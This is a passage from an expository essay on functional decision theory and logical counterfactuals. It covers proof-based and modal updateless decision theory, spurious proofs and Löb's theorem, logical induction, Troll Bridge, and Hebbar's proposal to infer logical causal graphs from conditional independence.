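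In FDT's terms, Leong proposes finding another function *f*′ that returns *b* on input *x* and otherwise resembles *f* in ways he has not yet specified. The agent then replaces *f* with *f*′ in every process that depends on *f*. This makes the matching change that Yudkowsky and Soares said an FDT′ agent would need, without supposing that *f* itself behaves differently. Leong still needs to know which processes depend on *f*.

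Sometimes an agent knows too much to have more than one consistent option. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, anyone who sees the million will take only one box. In Leong's solution, the agent sets aside her knowledge of what she will decide, and also the sight of the full box, since it would reveal her decision. Two consistent scenarios remain. In one, she sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. She compares them and takes one box.

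Leong acknowledges that the predictor has to consider what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, even though no two-boxer ever sees one if the predictor is perfect. He therefore lets the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that *describes* this impossible situation. The agent can receive such a description even though the situation could not arise.

Erasing too much also causes problems. Suppose that after taking one box, the agent can choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after taking both, between nothing and $10 million. If she forgets everything about how she decides, she no longer knows what she would choose later, so she can't tell what either first step is worth. Leong proposes comparing policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million, for a total of $10,001,000, compared with $1,002,000 for the best policy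 that starts with one box.

These examples work because few stories are consistent with a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, four stories are consistent, since the box can be full or empty whichever act the agent chooses. The agent then needs to know how much weight to give each. If she weighted them by how often act and prediction match, she would take one box. But by the same method she would choose not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking and cancer occur together just as reliably.

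To get both of FDT's verdicts, she would have to let the prediction vary with her choice while keeping the lesion fixed. Leong starts from a causal model, which could show that the predictor studied her function and that the lesion came before it. That would be enough for these two problems, but for twins, who have no causal influence on each other, she would need another reason to change both functions at once.

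Leong partly accepts that the answer depends on the agent's point of view. He imagines two people who each choose A or B, and a predictor who knows that both will choose A. The predictor truthfully tells the first person that the other will choose A, and the second that the other will choose the same as she does. The first should treat the other's choice as fixed, while the second should treat it as varying with her own. On this view, a graph shows what remains open given what an agent knows, so two people with different information can correctly draw different arrows.

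Leong leaves the rules for forgetting informal, and says that if no erasure produces consistent alternatives, there is no decision problem. He contrasts his approach with one that keeps the false supposition and uses proofs to find its consequences, with a safeguard against deriving nonsense. He regards the second approach as a trick that lets an agent act as though she had forgotten her decision without forgetting it.

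## Replacing the graph with proofs about the agent's output

The approach that Leong calls a trick predates equation (4). In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) tried to state updateless decision theory with a logical graph but could not say how to construct one. They imagine a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. A method that detects exact copies would miss this opponent, and it might also miss an exact copy written in another programming language. They therefore described a second version with no graph, in which the agent relies on whatever she can prove would follow from her output.

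### Searching for proofs instead of following arrows

In this version the agent and the world are both computer programs. The agent's program, A(), returns an act. The world's program, U(), runs A() somewhere inside it and returns the utility of the outcome. Each can refer to the other's code by quining. The agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, starting with the outcome she likes best:

```
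for each outcome u, from best to worst:
    for each act a:
        if Peano arithmetic proves "A() = a → U() = u":
            return a
return the first act on the list
```

Soares and Fallenstein let the agent choose whole policies, but single acts are enough for Newcomb's problem. They also give her an oracle that reports whether a proof exists, since an ordinary program could search for one forever. They intend the algorithm to define the best choice, not to be run.

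Suppose that Newcomb's predictor simply runs the agent's code. The world is then:

```
U():
    prediction := A()
    if prediction = "one box":  box_B := 1,000,000
    otherwise:                  box_B := 0
    act := A()
    if act = "one box":         return box_B
    otherwise:                  return box_B + 1,000
```

The agent first considers the payoff of $1,001,000. If she could prove that two-boxing yields this much, she would two-box, and the program would return $1,000. Peano arithmetic would then have proved something false. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the same argument rules out a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000.

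She moves on to $1,000,000. If A() = "one box", then the first line of U() sets the prediction to "one box", so box B contains $1,000,000. The act is also "one box", so U() returns $1,000,000. This completes the proof, so she takes one box.

The step from "A() = one box" to "prediction = one box" replaces the arrow from Fiona's output node to the prediction. If the predictor ran a different program B() that always gave the same answer as A(), the proof would need an extra lemma, A() = B(). The agent doesn't have to be told where her copies are, because she finds them in the course of finding the proof. The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way, with the second call to A() determining what the twin does.

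Soares and Fallenstein's example is a kind of blackmail. A researcher who has the agent's original source code can plant a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless she pays him $100 million. He plants it only if he is confident that she will pay. The agent looks first for a proof that some policy costs her nothing. There is no such proof for paying, but there is one for refusing, because the instance of her program that the researcher studies would also refuse. She therefore refuses, as Fiona does in mechanical blackmail.

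A programmer still has to write U(). If it contains the predictor's actual code, the agent can discover the link for herself, which is an advance on equation (4). But if the programmer knows only that the predictor is right 99% of the time, he could have U() return an expected value, with the prediction equal to A() in 99% of cases. The agent would then prove that one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, which are Fiona's figures. In the smoking lesion problem, he could give cancer a fixed probability that doesn't mention A(), and she would prove that smoking is worth $1,000 more. In both programs he decides what depends on her output by choosing where to write "A()", just as Yudkowsky and Soares decide it by choosing where to draw an arrow.

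### When nothing can be proved about the predictor

Now suppose the predictor is a perceptive person whose judgement has matched people's choices 99 times in 100. Her judgement is some process B(), but no proof connects it to A(). Her record is excellent evidence that B() will match A(), but the algorithm can use only proofs.

If Peano arithmetic can prove what B() returns, the agent will treat the prediction as a fixed fact. If it proves that B() returns "one box", she can prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so she takes both boxes. If it proves that B() returns "two boxes", she can prove that two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing, so she again takes both. This is Carl's reasoning, and an accurate predictor will have left box B empty.

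If Peano arithmetic cannot settle what B() returns, the agent cannot prove an exact payoff for either act, so she takes whichever act the programmer listed first. Demski, in a comment on a later version of the theory, suggests looking for lower bounds instead of exact values. That gives her a reason to choose, but it favours two-boxing, because she can prove that two-boxing yields at least $1,000 and only that one-boxing yields at least $0.

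So the proof-based agent one-boxes against a simulation and two-boxes against a good judge of character. A functional decision theorist might accept this, as Demski was willing to accept two-boxing against a predictor who uses only nationality. But Yudkowsky and Soares want the dependence to weaken gradually as the link weakens, and here it disappears as soon as there is no proof.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, devised by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, in which this works against the agent. She and a human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and expects her to adjust. She can simulate him completely, proves that he writes 9, and writes 1, so she gets $1 and he gets $9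 even though she is the better predictor. He chose 9 by thinking about how she would respond, so someone drawing a graph might well have put an arrow from her output to his number, but she treats the 9 as fixed in her proofs.

### The five-and-ten problem

The agent in Newcomb's problem depended on searching from the best outcome down. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems faced by agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows what can go wrong with a different search. The agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money:

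```
A():
    search for a proof of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
    if a proof turns up with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                       return 10

U():
    return whatever A() returns
```

She should find no proof that $5 is better and so take the $10 by default. But if she searches long enough, she will take the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". One might expect Peano arithmetic to prove □P → P for every sentence P, since this only asserts that whatever is provable is true. According to Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway:

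```
if □P → P is provable, then P is provable
```

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The agent's proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the search finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A() returns 5.
3. U() therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A() does not return 10, so the second half is true as well, because a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true.
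5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The search does find this proof, and the agent takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* calls such a proof *spurious*. The statement "if she takes the $10, she gets nothing" is true only because she doesn't take the $10, and she doesn't take it because she has proved the statement. Her reasoning contains no mistake, so more thinking cannot correct her choice.

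Self-fulfilling proofs can arise even when the agent has no oracle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies once the limit is high enough. Two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if, and only if, it finds a short enough proof that the other will. A proof that they both cooperate would make them both cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and they cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had already used the logic of provability to build programs that cooperate even when their code differs, and never cooperate with an opponent who defects. Self-fulfilling proofs are therefore part of what lets proof-based agents do well with each other, so a theorist cannot simply ban them.

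Making the agent look for any proof about the two acts and follow the first one she finds doesn't reliably help either. If she tries short proofs first, she will take the $10, since the ordinary proof for it is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* adds a long, irrelevant calculation to the part of the world's program that handles the better act. The ordinary proof has to follow this calculation through, which makes it longer. The spurious proof can skip the calculation, so it may now be shorter. The agent's choice between $5 and $10 would then depend on how the program is written, even though it does the same thing as before.

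Fiona has no such difficulty. Her graph has one path, from the output node to the act to the money. Even if she is certain that she will take the $5, that doesn't affect her calculation of what she would get by taking the $10.

### What modal updateless decision theory changes

Slepnev's remedy was to change how the agent uses her proofs. The resulting theory is called *modal* updateless decision theory because its agents can be described in modal logic, with □ standing for provability. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which Slepnev posted as cousin_it (2017), starts with an agent who has one yes-or-no choice and one goal. She acts if and only if she can prove that acting implies her goal is met. If her goal is to act, she acts. If her goal is not to act, Löb's theorem shows that she acts only if arithmetic is inconsistent. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, she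 doesn't act, and so meets her goal.

With more options, the agent finds every provable sentence of the form "if I take this act, I get this outcome" and takes the act paired with the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm gets the same result by checking outcomes from best to worst and stopping at the first proof.

In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first asks whether any act provably yields $10. Taking the $10 does, as the code of U() shows. If she acted on a proof that taking the $5 also yields $10, she would receive only $5 and the proof would be false, but arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods. So she takes the $10 without ever asking whether it provably yields $0. The earlier agent could reject the $10 because of a proof that taking it yields $0.

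Demski points out that this search order contains a hidden *chicken rule*. Under an explicit chicken rule, an agent who proves that she won't take an act takes it immediately. In modal updateless decision theory, an agent who proved that she wouldn't take an act could also prove that it led to the best outcome, and so would take it. If arithmetic is consistent, she therefore can't prove that she will avoid an act that she does avoid, unless she gets the best outcome anyway, in which case some spurious proofs survive but do no harm. The logician Benja Fallenstein notes this exception in a comment on Slepnev's post.

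*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a more general guarantee for problems in which the world runs the agent's program and the outcome provably depends only on her act. In any such problem, the agent gets the best available outcome if she is allowed a strong enough assumption about the consistency of arithmetic. This holds for both the descending search and the open chicken rule. Equation (4) has no comparable guarantee, and its success always depends on the graph.

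The guarantee does not extend to predictors who reason about the agent instead of running her. Suppose a predictor rewards her only if he can *prove* what she will do. He can easily prove that a program hard-wired to take one box will do so, but it is much harder to prove this about an agent whose choice depends on there being no proof of anything better. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* considers an agent who moves to a stronger proof system whenever her search fails, and finds that she can do worse against such a predictor than a program that always performs the same act. The predictors that motivated FDT are more like this one than like a simulator, because they usually reason about people without being able to run them.

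The theory also does not determine what would happen if another program behaved differently. Soares and Fallenstein apply the algorithm to a program that always returns "Low", in a world where High pays 3, Medium pays 2 and Low pays 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not return Medium, and therefore also that if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3. The algorithm may then rate Medium as the program's best choice. When the agent evaluates herself, her own choice would refute such a proof, but nothing refutes it when she evaluates this program. Fiona could draw a graph for the program and read off the right payoffs, although Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what a rock with "Low" written on it could have chosen.

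### Conditioning on an uncertain output

When Yudkowsky and Soares mention the hope of conditioning on a logical sentence instead of using G, they call the result an evidential version of FDT:

```
FDT(P, x) = argmax over a in A of  E( V | FDT(P̲, x̲) = a )
```

The agent conditions on what her function returns, as Eve conditions on her act. This solves Newcomb's problem without any arrows in a graph, as long as she expects the prediction to match her output. Suppose she gives "two boxes" a probability of 0.3, and "two boxes, and box B is full" a probability of 0.003. Dividing the second by the first gives a 1% chance that the box is full if her function returns "two boxes", so two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000.

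As with Eve, the division fails if she is certain that she will do something else, because both numbers are then zero and 0/0 is undefined. In standard probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1, so an ideal reasoner who knows her own code will always be certain what she will do, and the division will fail for every other action.

The answer can still be unreasonable even when a little doubt makes the division possible. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent who always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits. Given that she goes right, she is probably malfunctioning, so she expects bad outcomes. She therefore goes left, even if the path on the right is better.

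The evidential version needs good probabilities for mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In 2016, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a way to produce them, called *logical induction*. It treats the probability of a sentence as its price in a market. Simple programs trade in the sentences, and the prices must prevent any trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the outputs of certain programs follow a pattern, a trader that bets on the pattern can profit until the prices reflect it, which often happens long before anyone proves what the next program will return. An agent with such a market can be uncertain about her own output and condition on it.

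But in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant shows that the five-and-ten problem comes back. His agent faces the choice repeatedly and always takes the bill with the higher expected value according to the market. Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the $10, with the bets called off if it takes the $5. These bets push down the estimated value of the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing and can keep making the same bets forever.

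A commenter says that this particular case doesn't arise if the market has to be consistent with simple logical relations and anything already proved. But the commenter acknowledges that logical induction was supposed to help where the agent can't prove what her acts lead to.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore by occasionally acting at random. She then sometimes takes the $10, the trader loses his bets, and she learns to take the $10 nearly every time. For most choices this seems a reasonable tradeoff, although Garrabrant warns that a random act could be disastrous.

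Exploration has a worse effect in problems like Newcomb's. Garrabrant adds a large reward that the agent receives if a predictor with the same information expects her to take the $5. When the agent explores, the predictor doesn't know it, so the prediction is the same whichever bill she takes, and the $10 always earns her more. She learns to take the $10, the predictor learns to expect this, and she misses the large reward. Her exploration is in effect the randomised trial that MacDermott and colleagues describe for CDT, and it leads her to CDT's verdict. She would learn to take the $5 only if the predictor could foresee her random choices.

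The evidential version also loses the feature that lets Fiona turn down the thousand dollars when the other box is full. Garrabrant imagines an agent who knows whether a bit is 0 or 1 and a predictor that does not. If the bit is 1, she gets a large reward provided that the predictor expects her to take the $5 when it is 0. Her best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. But once she knows that the bit is 0, she gains nothing by taking the $5 instead of the $10, so she always takes the $10. In an ordinary problem, she could go back to her prior and choose a policy for both cases, as updateless decision theory recommends. A logical inductor has no such prior to return to, since its earlier prices only reflect a less informed market. In equation (4), the graph takes the place of returning to a prior, because it has an arrow from the output node for "0" to the prediction.

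### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, challenges the chicken rule itself. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10, and not crossing is worth 0. If she crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge with her on it, which is worth −10. Almost everyone believes Peano arithmetic is consistent, so crossing looks like a very good bet.

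A modal agent will refuse to cross. Her proof has the same form as the one in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that she can prove "if I cross, I get −10" and that she crosses. Given how she chooses, she must also have proved that crossing yields something better. Then arithmetic would prove two incompatible results for an act that she really performs, so it would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The statement "if I cross, I get −10" is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so she does not cross.

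Demski accepts this agent's refusal to cross, because she acts only on proofs and could never have proved that the bridge was safe: arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. He objects to her reasoning. He thinks she should be unsure what would happen if she crossed, but she is certain that the bridge would explode, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

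The refusal itself becomes a mistake if the agent can weigh risks. In Demski's second version, she gives probability zero to anything that logic refutes and otherwise chooses by conditional expected utility. She also follows the chicken rule, which makes her cross if she gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if she crosses for that reason. A similar proof makes her certain that crossing would end in an explosion. She therefore refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion would be, and would turn down a very likely gain of 10 to avoid losing 0.000001.

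Demski says that an exploring agent who uses logical induction would also eventually stop crossing, though he leaves out the proof. She might cross safely for a long while, collecting 10 each time, then find the argument and never cross again.

One commenter finds the agent's reasoning sane. If she crosses, she must have proved that crossing was safe, which she could do only if arithmetic were inconsistent, so she had better not cross. This is a fair defence of the first agent, who never acts without a proof, but not of the second, who could cross as a calculated risk. Demski compares the second agent to a chess player who rejects a strong move, reasoning that only a bad player would make it and that a bad player would go on to lose. The player should work out where the move leads before deciding what kind of player would make it.

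He also calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". An inconsistency in arithmetic would both make the agent cross and make the troll blow up the bridge. The agent treats crossing as evidence of the inconsistency, as Eve treats smoking as evidence of the lesion.

A graph would help here. Fiona would draw arrows from her output node to her act and from the consistency of arithmetic to the troll, but none from her output to the consistency of arithmetic. If *c* is her probability that arithmetic is consistent, crossing is worth 10*c* − 10(1 − *c*), so she crosses whenever *c* is above one half. In this case the missing arrow is easy to defend, since hardly anyone thinks that crossing a bridge could affect the axioms of arithmetic. But she left it out because she finds this obvious, and nothing in equation (4) helped her decide.

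Demski sees no easy fix for the proof-based theories. An agent with the chicken rule is vulnerable to Troll Bridge, but removing the rule brings back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. He thinks a full account of logical counterfactuals might remove the spurious proofs another way, but the search for proofs was meant to replace such an account.

### The verdicts with and without a graph

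| Problem | Fiona, with a hand-drawn graph | Modal updateless decision theory | Conditioning with logical induction and exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, predictor runs the agent's code | One box | One box | One box if the predictor foresees her exploration |
| Newcomb, no provable link | One box if someone draws the arrow | Both boxes or the default act | Both boxes if the predictor can't foresee her exploration |
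| $5 or $10 | $10 | $10 | $10, except when exploring |
| Troll Bridge | Cross | Stay | Stay, once she finds the proof |

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski offered modal updateless decision theory as a sign that FDT has some merit. Agents in the modal theory are deterministic, but what they can and cannot prove gives them a well-defined set of possibilities to compare. He added that it is "a bit awkward" to call the theory an example of FDT, because FDT is supposed to use functional graphs and the modal theory does not.

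The proofs cannot be turned into the missing graph. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove that if A() returns "one box", the prediction is "one box", but she can also prove the converse, so her proofs don't determine the direction of the arrow in Fiona's graph.

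## Inferring the graph from beliefs about logical facts

An agent has beliefs about logical facts that she has not yet worked out, and these beliefs can contain patterns that her proofs lack. In the post *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar (March 2026) proposes that she use these patterns to construct her logical graph.

Hebbar starts from the intuition that some logical facts cause others. In Newcomb's problem, he says, the fact that the agent's algorithm one-boxes causes the fact that the predictor fills the box, not the reverse. In pure mathematics, exactly two pairs of positive powers of 3 and 5 differ by 2 (3 and 5, and 27 and 25), and he takes this to be an effect of other arithmetic facts, not their cause. He thinks conditional independence can define this relation, just as it helps Pearl's methods find ordinary causes in data.

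For example, suppose Fiona has not worked out the millionth decimal digit of π or of *e*. Let A be the claim that the digit of π is a 7, B the claim that the digit of *e* is a 7, and C the claim that at least one of them is. She gives A and B a probability of 0.1 each and treats them as independent, so C has a probability of 0.19. If she learns that C is true, the probability of A rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If she then learns that B is true, B is enough to explain C, and the probability of A falls back to 0.1.

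So A and B, like the rain and the sprinkler, are independent at first and become correlated once Fiona learns C. This pattern fits a graph with arrows from A and B into C, but not a chain from A through C to B, in which A and B would be correlated from the start. She has found the direction of two arrows between mathematical facts without an experiment.

### Forgetting the answers

The pattern disappears once she calculates the digits. If neither is a 7, she gives A, B and C each a probability of zero. A claim with a probability of zero or one is independent of every other claim, so she has no correlations left to infer arrows from. The same would happen in Newcomb's problem if she became certain of both her output and the prediction.

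She therefore has to forget which facts are true while remembering how they bear on one another. Hebbar raises how to do this as an open question and suggests three sources for the probabilities it requires.

The simplest option is to use whatever model of the world Fiona already has. An agent with limited time must act before she has worked everything out, so Hebbar thinks it reasonable to require that her model give joint probabilities to logical facts. But the model might not include a way to forget, and he has no specific proposal for adding one. He mentions returning her to an earlier state or erasing particular arguments from her memory, and admits that such methods might be "janky". An earlier state could also be too early. Before Fiona heard of the predictor, she did not know her output, but she also had no beliefs about how the prediction related to it.

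A logical inductor, the market that prices unproved sentences, makes going back easier because it revises its prices in steps. Fiona could return to a step at which the prices still left a fact uncertain. But the prices also take time to reflect that two programs tend to agree. She needs a step late enough that the prices reflect the match between the prediction and her output, but early enough that they don't yet settle what her output is. If her function is easy to compute, there may be no such step.

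Hebbar's other suggestion avoids forgetting altogether. It adapts *algorithmic mutual information*, a measure of how much two strings of symbols have in common:

```
I(X ; Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)
```

K(X) is the length of the shortest program that prints X, and K(X, Y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings. If X and Y have a lot in common, one program that prints both can be shorter than two separate programs combined. By analogy, two facts are dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that having a proof of one helps in proving the other. Since people often become confident of a fact without proving it, Hebbar would use heuristic arguments in place of proofs. An argument stays the same length after Fiona has accepted its conclusion, so she can apply this test to facts she already knows. Hebbar would also want to check whether the resulting graphs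 match his intuitions about logical causes.

A commenter on the post objects that this measure can detect only positive dependence. One fact can make another less probable, but having a proof of the first never makes the second harder to prove. The objection matters little when the link is strict. If a contrary predictor always predicts the opposite of what Fiona will do, a proof that her output is "one box" is most of a proof that the prediction is "two boxes", so the measure detects the link. But if a predictor who is right 99% of the time happens to be wrong about Fiona, the argument for her actual output supports a prediction he didn't make and doesn't help to establish the one he did. The measure would miss this dependence because it is based only on what happened on this occasion.

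It also needs a threshold, which Hebbar does not supply. Nearly any two theorems of arithmetic share some definitions and lemmas, so without a threshold almost everything would depend on almost everything else.

### The procedure

Hebbar combines these ideas into a procedure:

1. Construct the logical graph.
   - (a) Write down an intuitive guess at the causal structure connecting all the logical facts of interest. **This step relies on intuition.**
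   - (b) Check whether the facts have the conditional independences that the graph implies, and revise the graph until they do. If the agent's probabilities for the facts are far from 0 and 1, she checks her actual joint distribution. If some are close to 0 or 1, she either takes her model back to an earlier state or measures how much the heuristic arguments share.
2. Intervene on the output node. Forget all observations of facts downstream of it, cut its connections with facts upstream of it, and then condition on its having the value in question.
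3. Never update on observations. The agent bets differently instead, so that in most situations she behaves much as she would have if she had updated.

He says that a proper formalisation would eliminate step 1a, but the procedure as it stands is closer to how he would analyse a problem.

Step 3 prevents a form of double counting that arises in the *Sleeping Beauty* problem. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and puts the agent to sleep. If the coin lands heads, he wakes her once. If it lands tails, he wakes her twice and erases her memory of the first waking. Under the popular self-indication assumption, she should think tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes, because tails produces twice as many wakings. But Fiona also supposes that she acts the same way each time she wakes, so any bet on tails counts twice.

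Suppose that at each waking she can bet on tails, winning $1 if she is right and losing $3 if she is wrong. With both adjustments, the bet seems to be worth 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, a gain of about 33 cents. In fact she would win $2 on half of the tosses and lose $3 on the other half, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she doesn't update on waking, she calculates the loss correctly and declines.

Hebbar considers this remedy unfortunate because the agent must still learn from logical arguments, so she has to distinguish between working something out "internally" and reading it off a calculator, which counts as an observation. He calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly". It is especially awkward for FDT, because the theory's defenders explain subjunctive dependence by saying that a calculator's display depends on the same arithmetic as everyone else's calculations.

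### Four versions of the intervention

Step 2 also involves a choice, which Hebbar illustrates with Parfit's hitchhiker, whom a driver rescues only if he predicts that she will pay him in town. Suppose that Fiona is the hitchhiker. Rescue is worth 1,000 to her, and paying costs 1. She is now in town, and her graph is roughly this:

```
output node ("in town") → driver's prediction → rescue → value
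output node ("in town") → payment → value
rescue → payment
```

In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so an agent who is still deciding cannot have observed it. It makes no difference whether Pearl's operator tells her to forget the downstream facts, because she doesn't know any. In a logical graph it does. Being in town is downstream of Fiona's output, and she can see that she is in town. She can also choose whether to cut the arrows leading into the output node, which gives four versions:

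| Version | Cuts incoming arrows? | Forgets downstream facts? | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut only | Yes | No | 999 | 1,000 | No |
| Cut and forget | Yes | Yes | 999 | 0 | Yes |
| Condition only (EDT) | No | No | 999 | 1,000 | No |
| Forget only | No | Yes | 999 | 0 | Yes |

(The values for the two versions that don't forget assume that the driver very occasionally makes a mistake. If he were perfect, nobody who refuses would ever reach town.)

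Fiona has to know which way the graph's arrows run before she can tell which facts to forget. If she drew the driver's prediction upstream of her output, her rescue would no longer be downstream of her output, so she would remember that she was in town and refuse to pay.

Hebbar argues that anyone who wants FDT to recommend paying without an earlier commitment must choose one of the versions that forget. This supports forgetting only if one already accepts that the hitchhiker should pay without such a commitment. Hebbar also says that a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason", and a commenter notes a tension between this and his comparing theories by their answers. Hebbar allows that one could instead reject his analysis and say that the hitchhiker should pay only because of a commitment.

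Forgetting also matters less than it seems to once step 3 applies. An agent who never updates on observations has not updated on being in town, so she has nothing to forget, and she would pay even under the two versions that don't forget. The four versions then differ only over downstream facts that she has worked out by reasoning, for example by proving from the driver's source code that he will rescue her.

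### A digit that the agent cannot forget

The *logical counterfactual mugging* also involves a fact of this kind, but the fact is not downstream of the agent's output. Suppose a predictor bases his behaviour on a distant digit of π. If the digit is even, he gives Fiona $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $100 had it been odd. If it is odd, he asks her for the $100. Before anyone works out the digit, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Fiona then works out that the digit is odd, and he asks her for the $100.

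Hebbar says that his version of FDT does not pay. In Parfit's hitchhiker, Fiona forgets her rescue because it is downstream of her output. But her output does not affect the digit of π, so she still believes that it is odd and sees that paying would gain her nothing. To pay, she would need an extra rule that makes her act as though she had committed before learning the digit. Hebbar notes that CDT and EDT need the same rule, but says that his construction is less appealing than one that did not need it.

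Taken literally, step 3 makes the verdict depend on how she learned the digit. If she worked it out in her head, she has updated and refuses to pay. If she read it off a calculator, the digit counts as an observation, so she hasn't updated, still gives each parity a probability of one half, and pays. It is hard to believe that this difference should matter, so the example gives some support to Hebbar's complaint about the boundary.

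### Blackmail by proof

Hebbar also considers a version of XOR blackmail with no letter and no blackmailer. Early in life, before she has thought about any commitments, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. She also finds that burning the money is not a logical cause of whether she dies. Should she burn the money?

According to Hebbar, the forget-only version burns the money and the cut-and-forget version does not. This makes sense if the proof starts from facts that settle both matters:

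```
earlier facts → output node → burning the $10
earlier facts → death
```

If Fiona cuts the arrow that points into her output node, burning the money is no evidence about the earlier facts, so she keeps the money. If she leaves the arrow in place, burning the money is evidence that the earlier facts are ones that let her live.

But this result for the forget-only version depends on drawing the graph this way. She could instead add a separate node for the proved sentence, "exactly one of these will happen", with arrows into it from both burning and death. If that node were the only link between them, it would be downstream of her output, so even under the forget-only version she would forget it and keep the $10.

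Hebbar doesn't settle which version is better. He says someone with strong evidential intuitions might pay. Someone else might refuse because burning money doesn't prevent death, or because she would have wanted to commit to refusing before she found the proof. He also suggests that the situation may be impossible. In the usual story the agent learns of the connection from a letter, but an agent who follows step 3 doesn't update on letters. He finds it hard to imagine how she could prove the connection without one, unless burning the money really was a logical cause of whether she died.

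Hebbar also thinks the forget-only version of Fiona is more likely to cooperate with distant agents who reason as she does, because her cooperation is evidence of theirs. He finds that kind of cooperation compelling, though he can imagine rejecting it on reflection.

### Two graphs that fit the same beliefs

The main difficulty with Hebbar's proposal is that different graphs can imply exactly the same probabilities. Suppose that Fiona faces the ordinary Newcomb problem and has not yet decided. Let F be her function's output, R the prediction and A her act. She assigns probability 0.7 to F being "one box". She expects R to match F with probability 0.99, and A to match F with probability 0.98, since her hand might slip. Given F, she treats R and A as independent.

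Two graphs fit these beliefs:

```
Graph 1:   F → R  and  F → A
Graph 2:   R → F → A
```

Both imply that R and A are independent given F, and neither implies any other independence. They also agree on every number. For example, the probability that the output, the prediction and the act are all "one box" comes out as follows:

```
Graph 1:   P(F) × P(R | F) × P(A | F)  =  0.7   × 0.99   × 0.98  =  0.679
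Graph 2:   P(R) × P(F | R) × P(A | F)  =  0.696 × 0.9957 × 0.98  =  0.679
```

Bayes' rule guarantees the same agreement for every other combination. But the graphs disagree about what happens when Fiona intervenes on F. In Graph 1 the prediction changes with her output. In Graph 2 it is upstream of her output and keeps its probability of 0.696:

| Graph | Output set to "one box" | Output set to "two boxes" | Verdict |
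|---|---|---|---|
| F → R and F → A | $990,020 | $10,980 | One box |
| R → F → A | $696,020 | $696,980 | Both boxes |

Her beliefs do exclude some graphs. If arrows ran from both R and A into F, for instance, she would expect no correlation between prediction and act until she learned F. But Graph 1 and Graph 2 both pass the check in step 1b, so she has no reason to revise whichever one she wrote in step 1a. Whether she takes one box or two therefore depends on the intuition that Hebbar would like to eliminate.

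Hebbar calls this the biggest obstacle to grounding logical causation in conditional independence. He replies that real causal graphs are very rich, so if one thing does not cause another, some further dependence will probably prove it.

Adding one variable illustrates his idea. Suppose the predictor's program simulates Fiona and then reverses the answer if a certain pair of digits of π is 00, which accounts for its 1% error rate. Let N be the claim that the digits are 00. In both graphs, N has an arrow to R.

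In Graph 1, N affects the prediction but not Fiona's output, so learning N should leave her probability for an output of "one box" at 0.7. In Graph 2, N would affect her output through the prediction. Learning N lowers the probability of a "one box" prediction from 0.696 to 0.3, which would reduce the probability of a "one box" output to about 0.31. Fiona knows that she won't consult the digits of π when she decides, so her probability should stay at 0.7. If she assumes, as Pearl's methods do, that this independence is not a coincidence, she can rule out Graph 2.

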